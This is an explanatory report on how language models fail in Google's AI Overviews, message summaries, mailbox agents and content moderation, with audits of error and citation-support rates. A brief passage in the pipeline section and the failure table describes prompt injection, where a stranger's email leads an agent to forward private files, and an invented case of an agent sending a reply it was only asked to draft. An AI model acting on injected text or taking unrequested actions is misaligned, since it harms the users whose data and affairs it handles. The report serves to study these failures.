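# How language models fail in search, messaging and content moderation, and what the evidence shows

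## What do language models do inside search engines, inboxes, social feeds and moderation systems?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions, so that the same model can answer a question, shorten an email, sort posts or operate other software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT made LLMs famous, but by 2026 people also see LLM output they didn't ask for, including answers above search results, one-line summaries of unread messages and replies under social media posts. Platforms also use LLMs out of users' sight to help decide which posts stay up.

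### Why fluent text can be false

Language models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but many facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, for example, so a model whose training text barely covers the date can only guess a plausible one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such answers hallucinations, meaning statements by a model that neither its sources nor the facts support.

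Some of this follows from the training itself, as Kalai and colleagues prove. Imagine a test in which a model must sort statements into valid and invalid, half of them true ones from its training text and half random but plausible errors. Producing valid statements is in a sense harder than sorting them, since the writer must in effect reject every invalid alternative. The relation is

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

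where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong and err_sort is its share of mistakes in the sorting test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and of erroneous plausible statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is normally little after the first stage of training. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny and mistakes in sorting come back roughly doubled in writing. A related result is easier to picture. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from that first stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in the text is true.

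Some false answers may still be avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger proof, by Ziwei Xu and co-authors, that no LLM can be free of hallucination across all inputs, but that proof counts any departure from the correct output as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that only replied "I don't know" would make no errors. *The System Hallucination Scale* also reviews evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty.

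Models keep guessing largely because of how developers score them. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know" and one gives a little. On the nine, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right still earns a tenth of a point on average. The researchers propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold, and stating this penalty in the instructions. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so training on their preferences can also reward sounding sure.

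### Four pipelines

Inside a product, the language model is one of several components. The surrounding software determines what text the model receives and what happens to its output.

Google places an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results for some searches. Its software first determines whether to show one. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview appears when it adds something to the usual results and the company's systems have "high confidence" in its quality. Google tries to keep overviews off explicit, dangerous and highly sensitive topics, and off "data voids", which are searches for which the web holds little good material. Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders can only run searches and count how often overviews appear. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026)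 reports overviews for 13.7% of trending searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

Next, the software fetches pages, and the model then writes its answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model may also generate further searches. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. A customised version of Google's Gemini model then writes a few paragraphs, which the page displays with links to supporting sources.

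Each step can go wrong separately. The search may return a poor page, the model may misread a good one, or a link may lead to a page that lacks the claim. In its 2024 blog post *AI Overviews*, Google attributed most errors to misread queries and web pages, and said that overviews generally do not make things up as other LLM products might. Retrieval reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it cannot eliminate it, because training that rewards guessing still encourages a model to guess when the search returns nothing clear. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the individual claims in overviews. AI assistants with web access, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, follow much the same steps. So can a platform's chatbot when a user calls it into a public thread, where everyone reading sees the answer.

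To summarize messages, a phone or mail program gathers several texts and passes them to a model with an instruction to be brief. The model writes a one-line summary without searching the web. It has to leave things out, but the summary must preserve who spoke, in what order, and every "not". The summary normally has no citations, though the user can tap to open the originals. In *I/O 2026*, his keynote as Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026) announced a more ambitious version called Daily Brief. It draws on a user's inbox, calendar and task list, ranks what it finds and suggests next steps in a morning digest "built for skimming". Readers who skim are unlikely to open the originals, so they may not notice what the digest omits.

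With a mailbox agent the output no longer stops at text for a person to read. An agent is a model that can take actions, and it works in a loop:

1. The software gives the model the user's request, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, such as searching mail, opening a message, sending and deleting.
2. The model writes a plan, or goes straight to a line of text that names a tool and the details to use.
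3. Ordinary software carries out that line and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The model writes the next line, and the loop runs until the task is done or the software halts it.

Some products make the user confirm before the agent sends or deletes anything. Google's Gemini Spark runs around the clock on the company's servers, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a persistent agent that works across Gmail, Docs and Chrome. The owner's request and the contents of strangers' emails reach the model as one stream of text, so the model can mistake a line in an email for an instruction, a failure known as prompt injection.

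In moderation, the model receives a post and a written policy. It returns a label, perhaps "harassment" or "no violation", and the platform's software then removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a human reviewer. The author may then appeal. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* reports on a review by Google researchers, who found LLMs used in four stages: labelling examples to train other systems, detecting abuse, supporting review and appeals, and auditing the results. Running a large model on every post would cost too much, so platforms send easy cases to small, fast models and keep the large ones for ambiguous posts. Because the policy is in the prompt, a platform can change its rules without retraining anything. How useful the labels are depends on how many flags are right (precision), how many offending posts the system catches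 (recall) and how common such posts are (prevalence).

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it seems because LLMs also write the explanations that reviewers read. Help Net Security notes that these explanations can sound logical without reflecting how the model chose its label. Human moderators accept incorrect explanations more often when the text is fluent.

### Who sees the output

In May 2026, Pichai said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, up from the 2 billion Google reported in July 2025. AI Mode, the part of Google Search where users converse with a model, had passed 1 billion. The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, had 900 million and has since passed 1 billion, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The available figure for email is less precise. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates*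 (2026) lists Gmail among the products with over 3 billion users, but that counts people with mailboxes, and a model summarises or manages mail for only some of them.

These audiences differ in choice as well as size. People who open a chatbot have chosen to consult a machine and can stop, but people who search Google may be shown an AI Overview by default, even if they would have turned it down. According to Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users cannot switch overviews off, though they can pick a "Web" filter after each search to get plain links. Xu and colleagues suspect that many readers do not realise a machine wrote the answer, but they did not measure this. Deliberate use of chatbots for news is still modest. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of audiences worldwide used chatbots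 for news each week, up from 7%.

Users' inability to turn off AI Overviews became a political issue in November 2026. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026), an openly hostile article, relays a New York Times report that schools which ban Google's AI would lose access to its search engine. Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less", and that its AI features would lead pupils through problems step by step. The distinction between AI features that appear by default and those that users choose is also fading, since a follow-up question typed under an overview opens AI Mode. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, speaks of "one seamless search experience" across the two.

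### Six kinds of failure

The table groups failures from all four pipelines by what goes wrong. The examples are invented. The last column lists what someone would need to detect each failure.

| Failure | Invented example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| False content | A search answer gives Sunday opening hours for a library that closes on Sundays. | The facts |
| Content its source does not support | An answer describes a medicine as safe with grapefruit juice and cites a leaflet with no mention of grapefruit. | The cited page |
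| Missing context | Three messages report that a father fell, that an ambulance came and that he is fine. The summary reads "Dad fell, ambulance came". | All the original messages |
| Manipulation by outsiders | A plumber publishes twenty web pages in praise of the plumber's own firm, and a search answer recommends it as the best in town. | Knowledge of who wrote the source text, and why |
| Unequal treatment of groups | A moderation system removes a joke in one dialect and leaves the same joke up in another. | Many matched pairs of posts |
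| Wrong or unauthorised action | A user asks for a draft reply to a landlord. The agent sends it, and so gives notice on the flat. | The user's instructions and a log of the agent's actions |

False content and unsupported content are easy to confuse. The grapefruit claim may be true even though the leaflet doesn't mention it, and an answer can match its source word for word but be false because the source was a joke. Checking that a source supports an answer therefore doesn't establish that the answer is true. The rows can also overlap. If a stranger's email gets an agent to forward private files, an outsider has manipulated the system and the system has taken an unauthorised action. Unequal treatment is the hardest to see from a single case, because any one removal may be an ordinary mistake. One study that Help Net Security mentions covered more than 1,200 identity groups and reported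 systematic disparities in how safety filters treated marginalised people.

### Five kinds of evidence

The public learns of most failures through reports of single incidents. Xu and colleagues cite two from publishing: the music site Stereogum attributed the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue to AI Overviews, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90% following their arrival. The losses are real, but single cases cannot separate the effect of overviews from everything else that happened to the sites. An incident shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. Frequency is even harder to judge from incidents when a product has many users. If 2.5 billion people each saw just one overview a month, and one in a million of those answers was dangerously wrong, there would still be 2,500 dangerous answers a month. That is enough for constant news coverage,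 and the coverage could look the same if the rate were far higher.

Outsiders measure rates by running audits, in which they send chosen inputs to a live system and score the outputs. Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, each in a fresh browser with no history and all from one location in Virginia. Their percentages hold for trending searches from that location during those weeks, and may not apply to a signed-in user in another country asking a health question. An audit also cannot establish whether anyone believed the answers.

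Measuring a feature's effects on people calls for a randomised experiment, in which chance determines who gets the feature. Google stated in a 2025 document that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without increasing satisfaction. Both statements could be true, because people who choose to use overviews may differ from those who ignore them. Random assignment removes that difference, so the experiment is much better evidence of what the feature causes. Its results still depend on its participants, its period and the outcomes its designers chose to record.

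A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. It usually tests the model alone, without the retrieval, filters and screen layout that surround it in a product. The scoring can also mislead. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest will rank below one that gets 72 right and makes up answers to the other 28, though most people would prefer the first model in their search engine. Kalai and colleagues note that when another LLM grades the answers, it sometimes marks a confident wrong answer as correct.

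Only the company can count some things, such as its total number of users or removed posts, so the evidence for these is company disclosure. Fortune's figure of 2.5 billion, for example, is Google's own count. Because firms choose what to publish and when, statements that go against their interests deserve more weight. Google's admission on its help page that overviews "can and will make mistakes" therefore deserves more weight than its general assurance about hallucination, although the warning also helps protect Google legally and gives no error rate.

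## How often are AI answers to searches wrong?

Google could settle how often its AI Overviews are wrong by having people check a random sample of those it serves and publishing the result. It has not published such a figure, so the evidence comes from outside audits, whose headline error rates range from 9% to more than 60%. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions chosen and in what counts as an error.

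### Questions with one agreed answer

The figure newspapers quote most comes from Oumi, an AI startup that tested Google's AI overviews at the request of The New York Times. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions compiled by OpenAI, each with a single agreed answer. A program typed the questions into Google, tried again if no overview appeared, and saved each overview and the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview with the agreed answer, while Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the linked passages. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

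The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. However, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. These figures imply that the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

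One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google's overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to Facebook photos with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another question was when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the Hall's own list of members, which includes Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

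A Google spokesperson told the Times that the study "has serious holes," objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google also objected to using one AI model to judge another, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

The complaint that the test contains wrong answers is fair, but the effect is small. *SimpleQA*, a summary of how OpenAI built the benchmark, estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's answers are wrong. If overviews had answered all of those questions correctly and been marked wrong each time, their true error rate in February would have been closer to 6% than 9%. Oumi replies that Gemini models score within about three points of their original results on a corrected version that Google made from a quarter of the questions. Oumi also used the same answer key both times, so errors in the key cannot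 easily explain the rise in accuracy from 85% to 91%.

The objection to AI judges is stronger for the 56% figure than for the 91% figure, because deciding whether a passage fully supports a sentence takes more judgement than comparing two dates. Oumi checked its support-checking model by hand on only 25 accurate overviews, and from those it estimated an error rate of 3% or less. Oumi also can't see everything Google gives Gemini, so a claim that looks unsupported may come from a part of the page outside the linked passage. In that case the link is poor, but the claim isn't invented. Oumi has a product to sell, too, and uses its post to invite readers to build similar models on its platform.

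Google's best point is that the questions are unusual. OpenAI chose ones that at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary test, as The Decoder notes, so they are probably harder than most of what people look up. But OpenAI designed them for models without internet access, and a search engine presumably makes many of them easier. Oumi graded only the answer to the question, so a false detail elsewhere in the overview didn't count as an error. Oumi also dropped searches whose links it couldn't trace to a passage. The error rate for everyday searches could therefore be above or below 9%. The test is also becoming outdated, as Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026 and has since released Gemini 4.

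### Questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news, organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers. The report's percentages are based on 2,709 of these, all to a common set of 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

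The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An answer could count toward the 45% for lacking a link even if everything in it was true. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, and without it the overall figure would fall from 45% to about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

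Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. It also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Answers about settled facts had fewer problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

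Journalists who know a story can judge an answer better than another AI model can. But these journalists work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU report calls for regulators to act. Each question also came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few users would add that request, and it creates more chances for an assistant to credit a broadcaster with something it never reported.

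AI answers show signs of improving. In the BBC's share of the tests, the proportion of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. However, the comparison covers only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of several assistants between rounds. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the German broadcaster DW, which took part, mentions plans to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round seems to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the figures from October 2025.

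The closest thing to an update is a study by a different team using a different method. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day, they had a model write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. The chatbots averaged 88% correct. Gemini 3 Flash, which also wrote the questions, scored highest at 95.6%, while GPT-5 scored 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. All six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%.

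Questions are easier to answer with five options to choose from. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same chatbots the same questions with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, so the error rate more than doubled. The researchers expect accuracy in real use to be closer to the lower figure, or even below it, because users phrase their questions less precisely.

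Suzgun and colleagues also had three language models sort the 1,497 errors into eight categories to find out why the chatbots failed. In 38.8% of cases, the search had returned nothing useful. In another 32.7%, the chatbot had found a relevant page with different details and answered faithfully from that page. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language maritime sources give 10–12%. A chatbot that read those sources got the question wrong because its answer didn't match the article, though it might be defensible as general knowledge. Chatbots misread the correct source in only 3.3% of errors.

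The exact percentages are uncertain, since all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. But search problems outnumber misreadings by so much that they are probably still the more common cause. Improving search should therefore help more than improving the model that writes the answer, although that model often affects the search too, by wording the queries and choosing among the results. Publishers also affect what a search can find. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers to stay off its site, and three of the six chatbots almost never cited it, so some apparent search failures may be companies complying with a publisher's wishes.

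### Guessing and false premises

A model can decline to answer when a search finds nothing useful. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models do this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly; the rest are refusals. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 share the lowest rate on the firm's current board, 4%. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

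This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on half the rest is wrong on 10% of all questions. One that answers 50% correctly and guesses wrong on 4% of the rest is wrong on only 2%, but leaves nearly half unanswered. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the board, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy, and the scores don't measure how a model performs inside a search product.

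Chatbots are wrong more often when the question itself contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some of their news questions, as a user who misremembered the story might. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on the accurate questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones, and the one most prone to accepting the false detail did so 64% of the time.

Overviews have the same weakness. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested Google's AI features between May and July 2026 for its report *Google Search*, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Testers asked about events that had never happened, such as a Senate vote "yesterday" on a children's safety bill. AI Mode, Google's conversational search, corrected the mistake about 80% of the time, but overviews did so only about half the time. One overview reported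 a $400 million settlement in a case against TikTok that was still in court. Overviews were right 85–90% of the time on questions without a false premise, such as those about current officeholders and sports records.

### Why the figures range from 9% to over 60%

The highest well-known error rate, also one of the oldest, comes from *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (March 2025). Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since replaced those tools and few people use a search engine to trace an excerpt back to its article.

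| Test | Product | Task | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | AI Overviews | Tricky factual questions | A different answer from the agreed one | 9% |
| Common Sense Media, May–July 2026 | AI Overviews | Current facts, such as who holds an office | An out-of-date or inaccurate answer | 10–15% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Six chatbots with search | Details of the day's news, with five options | The wrong option | 12% |
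| Suzgun and colleagues, April 2026 | The same chatbots | Details of the day's news, without options | A different answer from the article's | About 30% |
| EBU, May–June 2025 | Four free assistants | Audience questions about the news | Any significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% (accuracy alone: 20%) |
| Tow Center, March 2025 | Eight AI search tools | Identifying an article from an excerpt | Wrong details of the article | Over 60% |

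The table can't show whether AI answers improved between 2025 and 2026, because almost everything differs from row to row. The two tests of overviews gave fairly similar results. In the first half of 2026, roughly one overview in ten was wrong on factual questions with one clear answer. Errors were more common for very recent events. When Common Sense Media asked about news stories from the preceding days, about a quarter of the answers from overviews and AI Mode contained some error.

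### Wrong answers per hour

Based on Oumi's percentage, TechSpot reported that Google users could be seeing more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year come to about 571 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million. But this counts every search, and many don't bring up an overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed that half do and that 9% of those overviews are wrong, which gives 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour.

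With the 13.7% activation rate that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, the result is smaller still:

571 million × 0.137 × 0.09 ≈ 7 million an hour

A single test result yields estimates of 57, 26 or 7 million wrong answers, depending mainly on a guess about how often overviews appear. The appearance rate comes from trending searches at one location in Virginia, while the error rate comes from tricky trivia questions. Multiplying them assumes that both hold for everything people type into Google. If overviews on ordinary searches were wrong only 3% of the time, the same calculation would give a little over 2 million. Any of these totals would be large, but they count an error about a museum's opening date the same as an error about a dose of medicine.

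### Correct answers that mislead

In January 2026, The Guardian reported on the AI overviews that Google showed to people who searched for the normal range of liver blood tests. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews...* (2026), these gave "masses of numbers, little context" and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that people with liver disease might think their results were normal and delay further care. Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that in many cases "the information was not inaccurate". Both could be right, because a range may be correct for one patient and falsely reassuring for another. Comparing the numbers with an answer key would not reveal this risk.

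Google removed the overviews for two of the searches, but only for specific phrases, not all health searches, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Slightly reworded versions could still bring up an overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. In November, Liver UK (2026) joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and other charities in asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information.

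An overview can also mislead by treating a baseless claim as one side of an argument. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) describe their week-long Australian study of searches about two such theories in January 2026. Overviews generally rejected, if briefly, the "chemtrails" theory that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather. They did worse on "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists describe as a plot to monitor and control residents. On that topic, 12.5% of overviews presented the false claims as part of a legitimate debate.

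The kind of answer tended to change with the wording of the search, for example between the neutral "15-minute cities" and "15 minute city segregation". In reply to "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", one overview described control as the aspect "where critics focus their backlash". That sentence is hard to mark false, since critics do focus on control, but it makes the alleged plot sound like a reasonable worry. Google told the researchers' publisher, The Conversation, that overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query", which is close to the researchers' complaint. The researchers add that Google will find it harder to deny being a publisher now that a Munich court has held it liable for false claims in an overview. The study covers only two conspiracy theories, so the 12.5% figure can't be applied to conspiracy theories in general.

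Grading a single answer can also mislead because the next user may get a different one. When Common Sense Media repeated identical history questions, 43% of the repeats differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective.

The most serious failures in the Common Sense Media tests came from messages that were not really requests for facts. Testers sent each feature 214 messages that the organisation judged to need a helpline or a medical referral. Overviews provided one in 58% of cases and AI Mode in 77%. A tester who had been searching about body image and weight loss typed "I feel better after I vomit". The overview replied that this was "completely normal" and explained the biology. That answer might suit someone with a stomach bug, but here it reassured a child who showed signs of an eating disorder. Both features also sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed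 in 2023.

Common Sense Media, which campaigns for stricter protection of children, wrote the test messages itself, so its percentages don't show how often real children get such replies. Google told the organisation that some of the replies have since changed, but the organisation had not checked this when it published. Still, the difference between AI Overviews and AI Mode suggests that Google could already have provided better answers. After searches about extreme weight loss, a tester asked about a red mark on the knuckles. The overview suggested eczema or contact dermatitis, which was sensible for that question alone. AI Mode, which takes earlier searches in a session into account, linked the mark to repeated vomiting and urged the tester to seek emergency care.

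## Do the cited pages support what the AI answer says?

The links in an AI answer let readers check it if the linked pages contain what the answer says, but the answer may still be false. Hours before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua fought in December 2025, a search for who had won returned an AI overview naming Paul. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that the only cited page making that claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

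*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) set the pattern for measuring whether cited pages support an AI answer. In early 2023, before Google had AI Overviews, the researchers sent 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They paid 34 annotators to judge whether the cited pages supported the sentences in the answers, but not whether those sentences were true. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

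Bing Chat had the most accurate citations of the four services, but annotators rated its answers the least useful. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because it copied sentences from its sources even when they didn't address the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution. The example shows that an answer can have excellent citations without being useful, but four services are too few to establish a general rule, and all of them have since changed or closed.

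### Which searches get an overview

Xu and colleagues ran this kind of check on Google's overviews in 2026. Their 55,393 trending searches produced 7,583 overviews, an activation rate of 13.7%. The rate varied widely with wording and topic. Overviews appeared for 84.3% of searches beginning with "how" and 39.8% of those beginning with "did", but only 9.5% of searches that weren't questions. By topic, the rate was 3.5% for beauty and fashion, 7.5% for politics, 26.6% for health and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure.

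Trending searches are an unusual sample. About half of these were about sport, and most were two or three words long. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues got AI overviews for 8.1% of trending searches but 51.5% of 5,000 searches chosen to represent real users. How new the topics were may explain some of the difference, since topics that had been trending for more than five days produced overviews more often than newer ones. When the researchers asked what individual American politicians were known for, they got an overview 93.8% of the time.

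Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found overviews on a still higher share of searches, 67% of those from the United States in 2025. Two thirds of their searches were questions, which probably explains much of the difference. The same searches returned overviews 42% of the time in 2024, so the increase came from Google, not from a change in what people type. For everyday searches, about half is the most reasonable estimate, and 13.7% is too low.

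### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single factual claims. An overview about the 2026 National Football League draft, for example, became 13 claims, including one that gave the first round's starting time and another that named a channel that would show it. The model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

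| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That finishing time for the 2025 ceremony, and the usual length of the show | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* was Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director. | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another | 1.4% |
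| Incorrect | Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. | A flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Tickets for the Coachella 2026 festival are available on AXS. | Other ticket sellers, but no mention of AXS | 7.0% |

The researchers count clear and vague claims as supported (89.0%) and claims with the other three labels as unsupported (11.0%). Most of the unsupported claims are ones that the cited pages don't mention, and many of those may be true. The incorrect claims are more troubling because the overview contradicts a page it cites.

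This scoring is lenient in some ways. The Oscars claim passed even though no page gave a finishing time for the 2026 show. A claim also passed if any of the cited pages supported it, even when the link beside it led to a different page. The typical overview cites eight pages, and few readers would open them all to find the right one.

Because a model did the checking, two human annotators reviewed samples of its work. Of the 1,379 claims it extracted from 100 overviews, only 24 were faulty, but it missed another 273 facts, about a sixth of the total, and so never labeled them. The annotators also reviewed 100 of its labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They accepted every "incorrect" and "omitted" label in the sample, which is good evidence that the model rarely applies those labels wrongly. The evidence is weaker for the "clear" label, which the model gave to more than 80,000 claims.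 The annotators checked only 20 of these and disagreed with one. If 5% of the clear claims were really unsupported, the unsupported share would rise from 11% to about 15%.

Other limits probably make the 11.0% too high. The researchers left out pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which are hard to collect automatically and made up 14.2% of all links. If those pages supported every claim counted as incorrect or omitted in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages had also changed before the researchers saved them. Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category counted as supported, mainly because many were weather forecasts and the cited sites had updated their figures. Paywalls hid part of the text on fewer than 1% of pages. For trending searches in the United States, a range of roughly 5% to 15% is a fairer estimate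 than 11.0%.

The cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims, the highest share for any topic, although that figure comes from only 74 overviews. It is also weak evidence that the advice was safe. The overviews on liver blood tests could have passed this check if their numbers matched the cited pages.

### From claims to whole answers

A reader sees a whole overview, not a single claim, so the chance that an overview contains at least one unsupported claim matters more to them. The 98,020 claims came from 7,491 overviews, or about 13 each. At 11% unsupported, that makes roughly 1.4 unsupported claims per overview. If each claim failed independently of the rest, like a separate roll of a die, the share of overviews with at least one would be

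1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 0.78

or 78%. But claims in the same overview share the same sources. If a search finds no good page on a subject, several claims are likely to fail together, and if it finds a thorough one, they may all pass. With the same total number of failures, bunching leaves more overviews with none. Overviews also vary in length, and the short ones have fewer chances to fail, which lowers the share further.

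Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of overviews, while the other 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim. These averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims each, and in 64 of them no claim had any support. The 58.1% is close to the 56% of correct answers that Oumi judged not fully supported in February, but the two tests used such different questions and scoring that the match may be a coincidence.

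Most overviews contained an unsupported claim, but that claim may be minor, such as the name of a ticket seller. The five labels don't separate minor details from an answer's main point. The 58.1% would also fall if the missing social media pages supported some of the claims.

### Does Google pick good sources?

Aral and colleagues found that the websites AI overviews cite are less credible on average than ordinary search results. Xu and colleagues, however, found them more credible, with an average score of 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page.

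Both teams scored whole websites, not individual pages. Aral and colleagues sent 11,372 searches, mostly questions from older research collections, as if from 243 countries. They scored the websites in the results using Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources as high, medium or low credibility, and merged the last two. Only about a fifth of the websites had a rating. Xu and colleagues used a finer scale that combines several sets of ratings, on which Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Their scale covered 60% of the overviews' links and 49% of the ordinary results.

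Xu's team argues that broad categories hide differences between sources in the same category. That can't be the whole explanation, because overviews still did better when the team repeated the comparison with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The choice of searches and countries probably also matters.

The comparison also depends on which ordinary results are counted. About 41% of the links on the first page led to social media and other sites where anyone can post, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews with only the top result or the top three, the ordinary results scored higher. When they kept only websites that appeared in one of two other sets of ratings, the gap shrank from 0.12 to less than 0.01. So overviews seem to score well mainly because they cite less social media than a full page of results, and there is little sign that they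 choose better publications. In the searches about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found almost no difference. Sources rated medium or low made up 11.4% of the sources in overviews and 10.6% of those in ordinary results.

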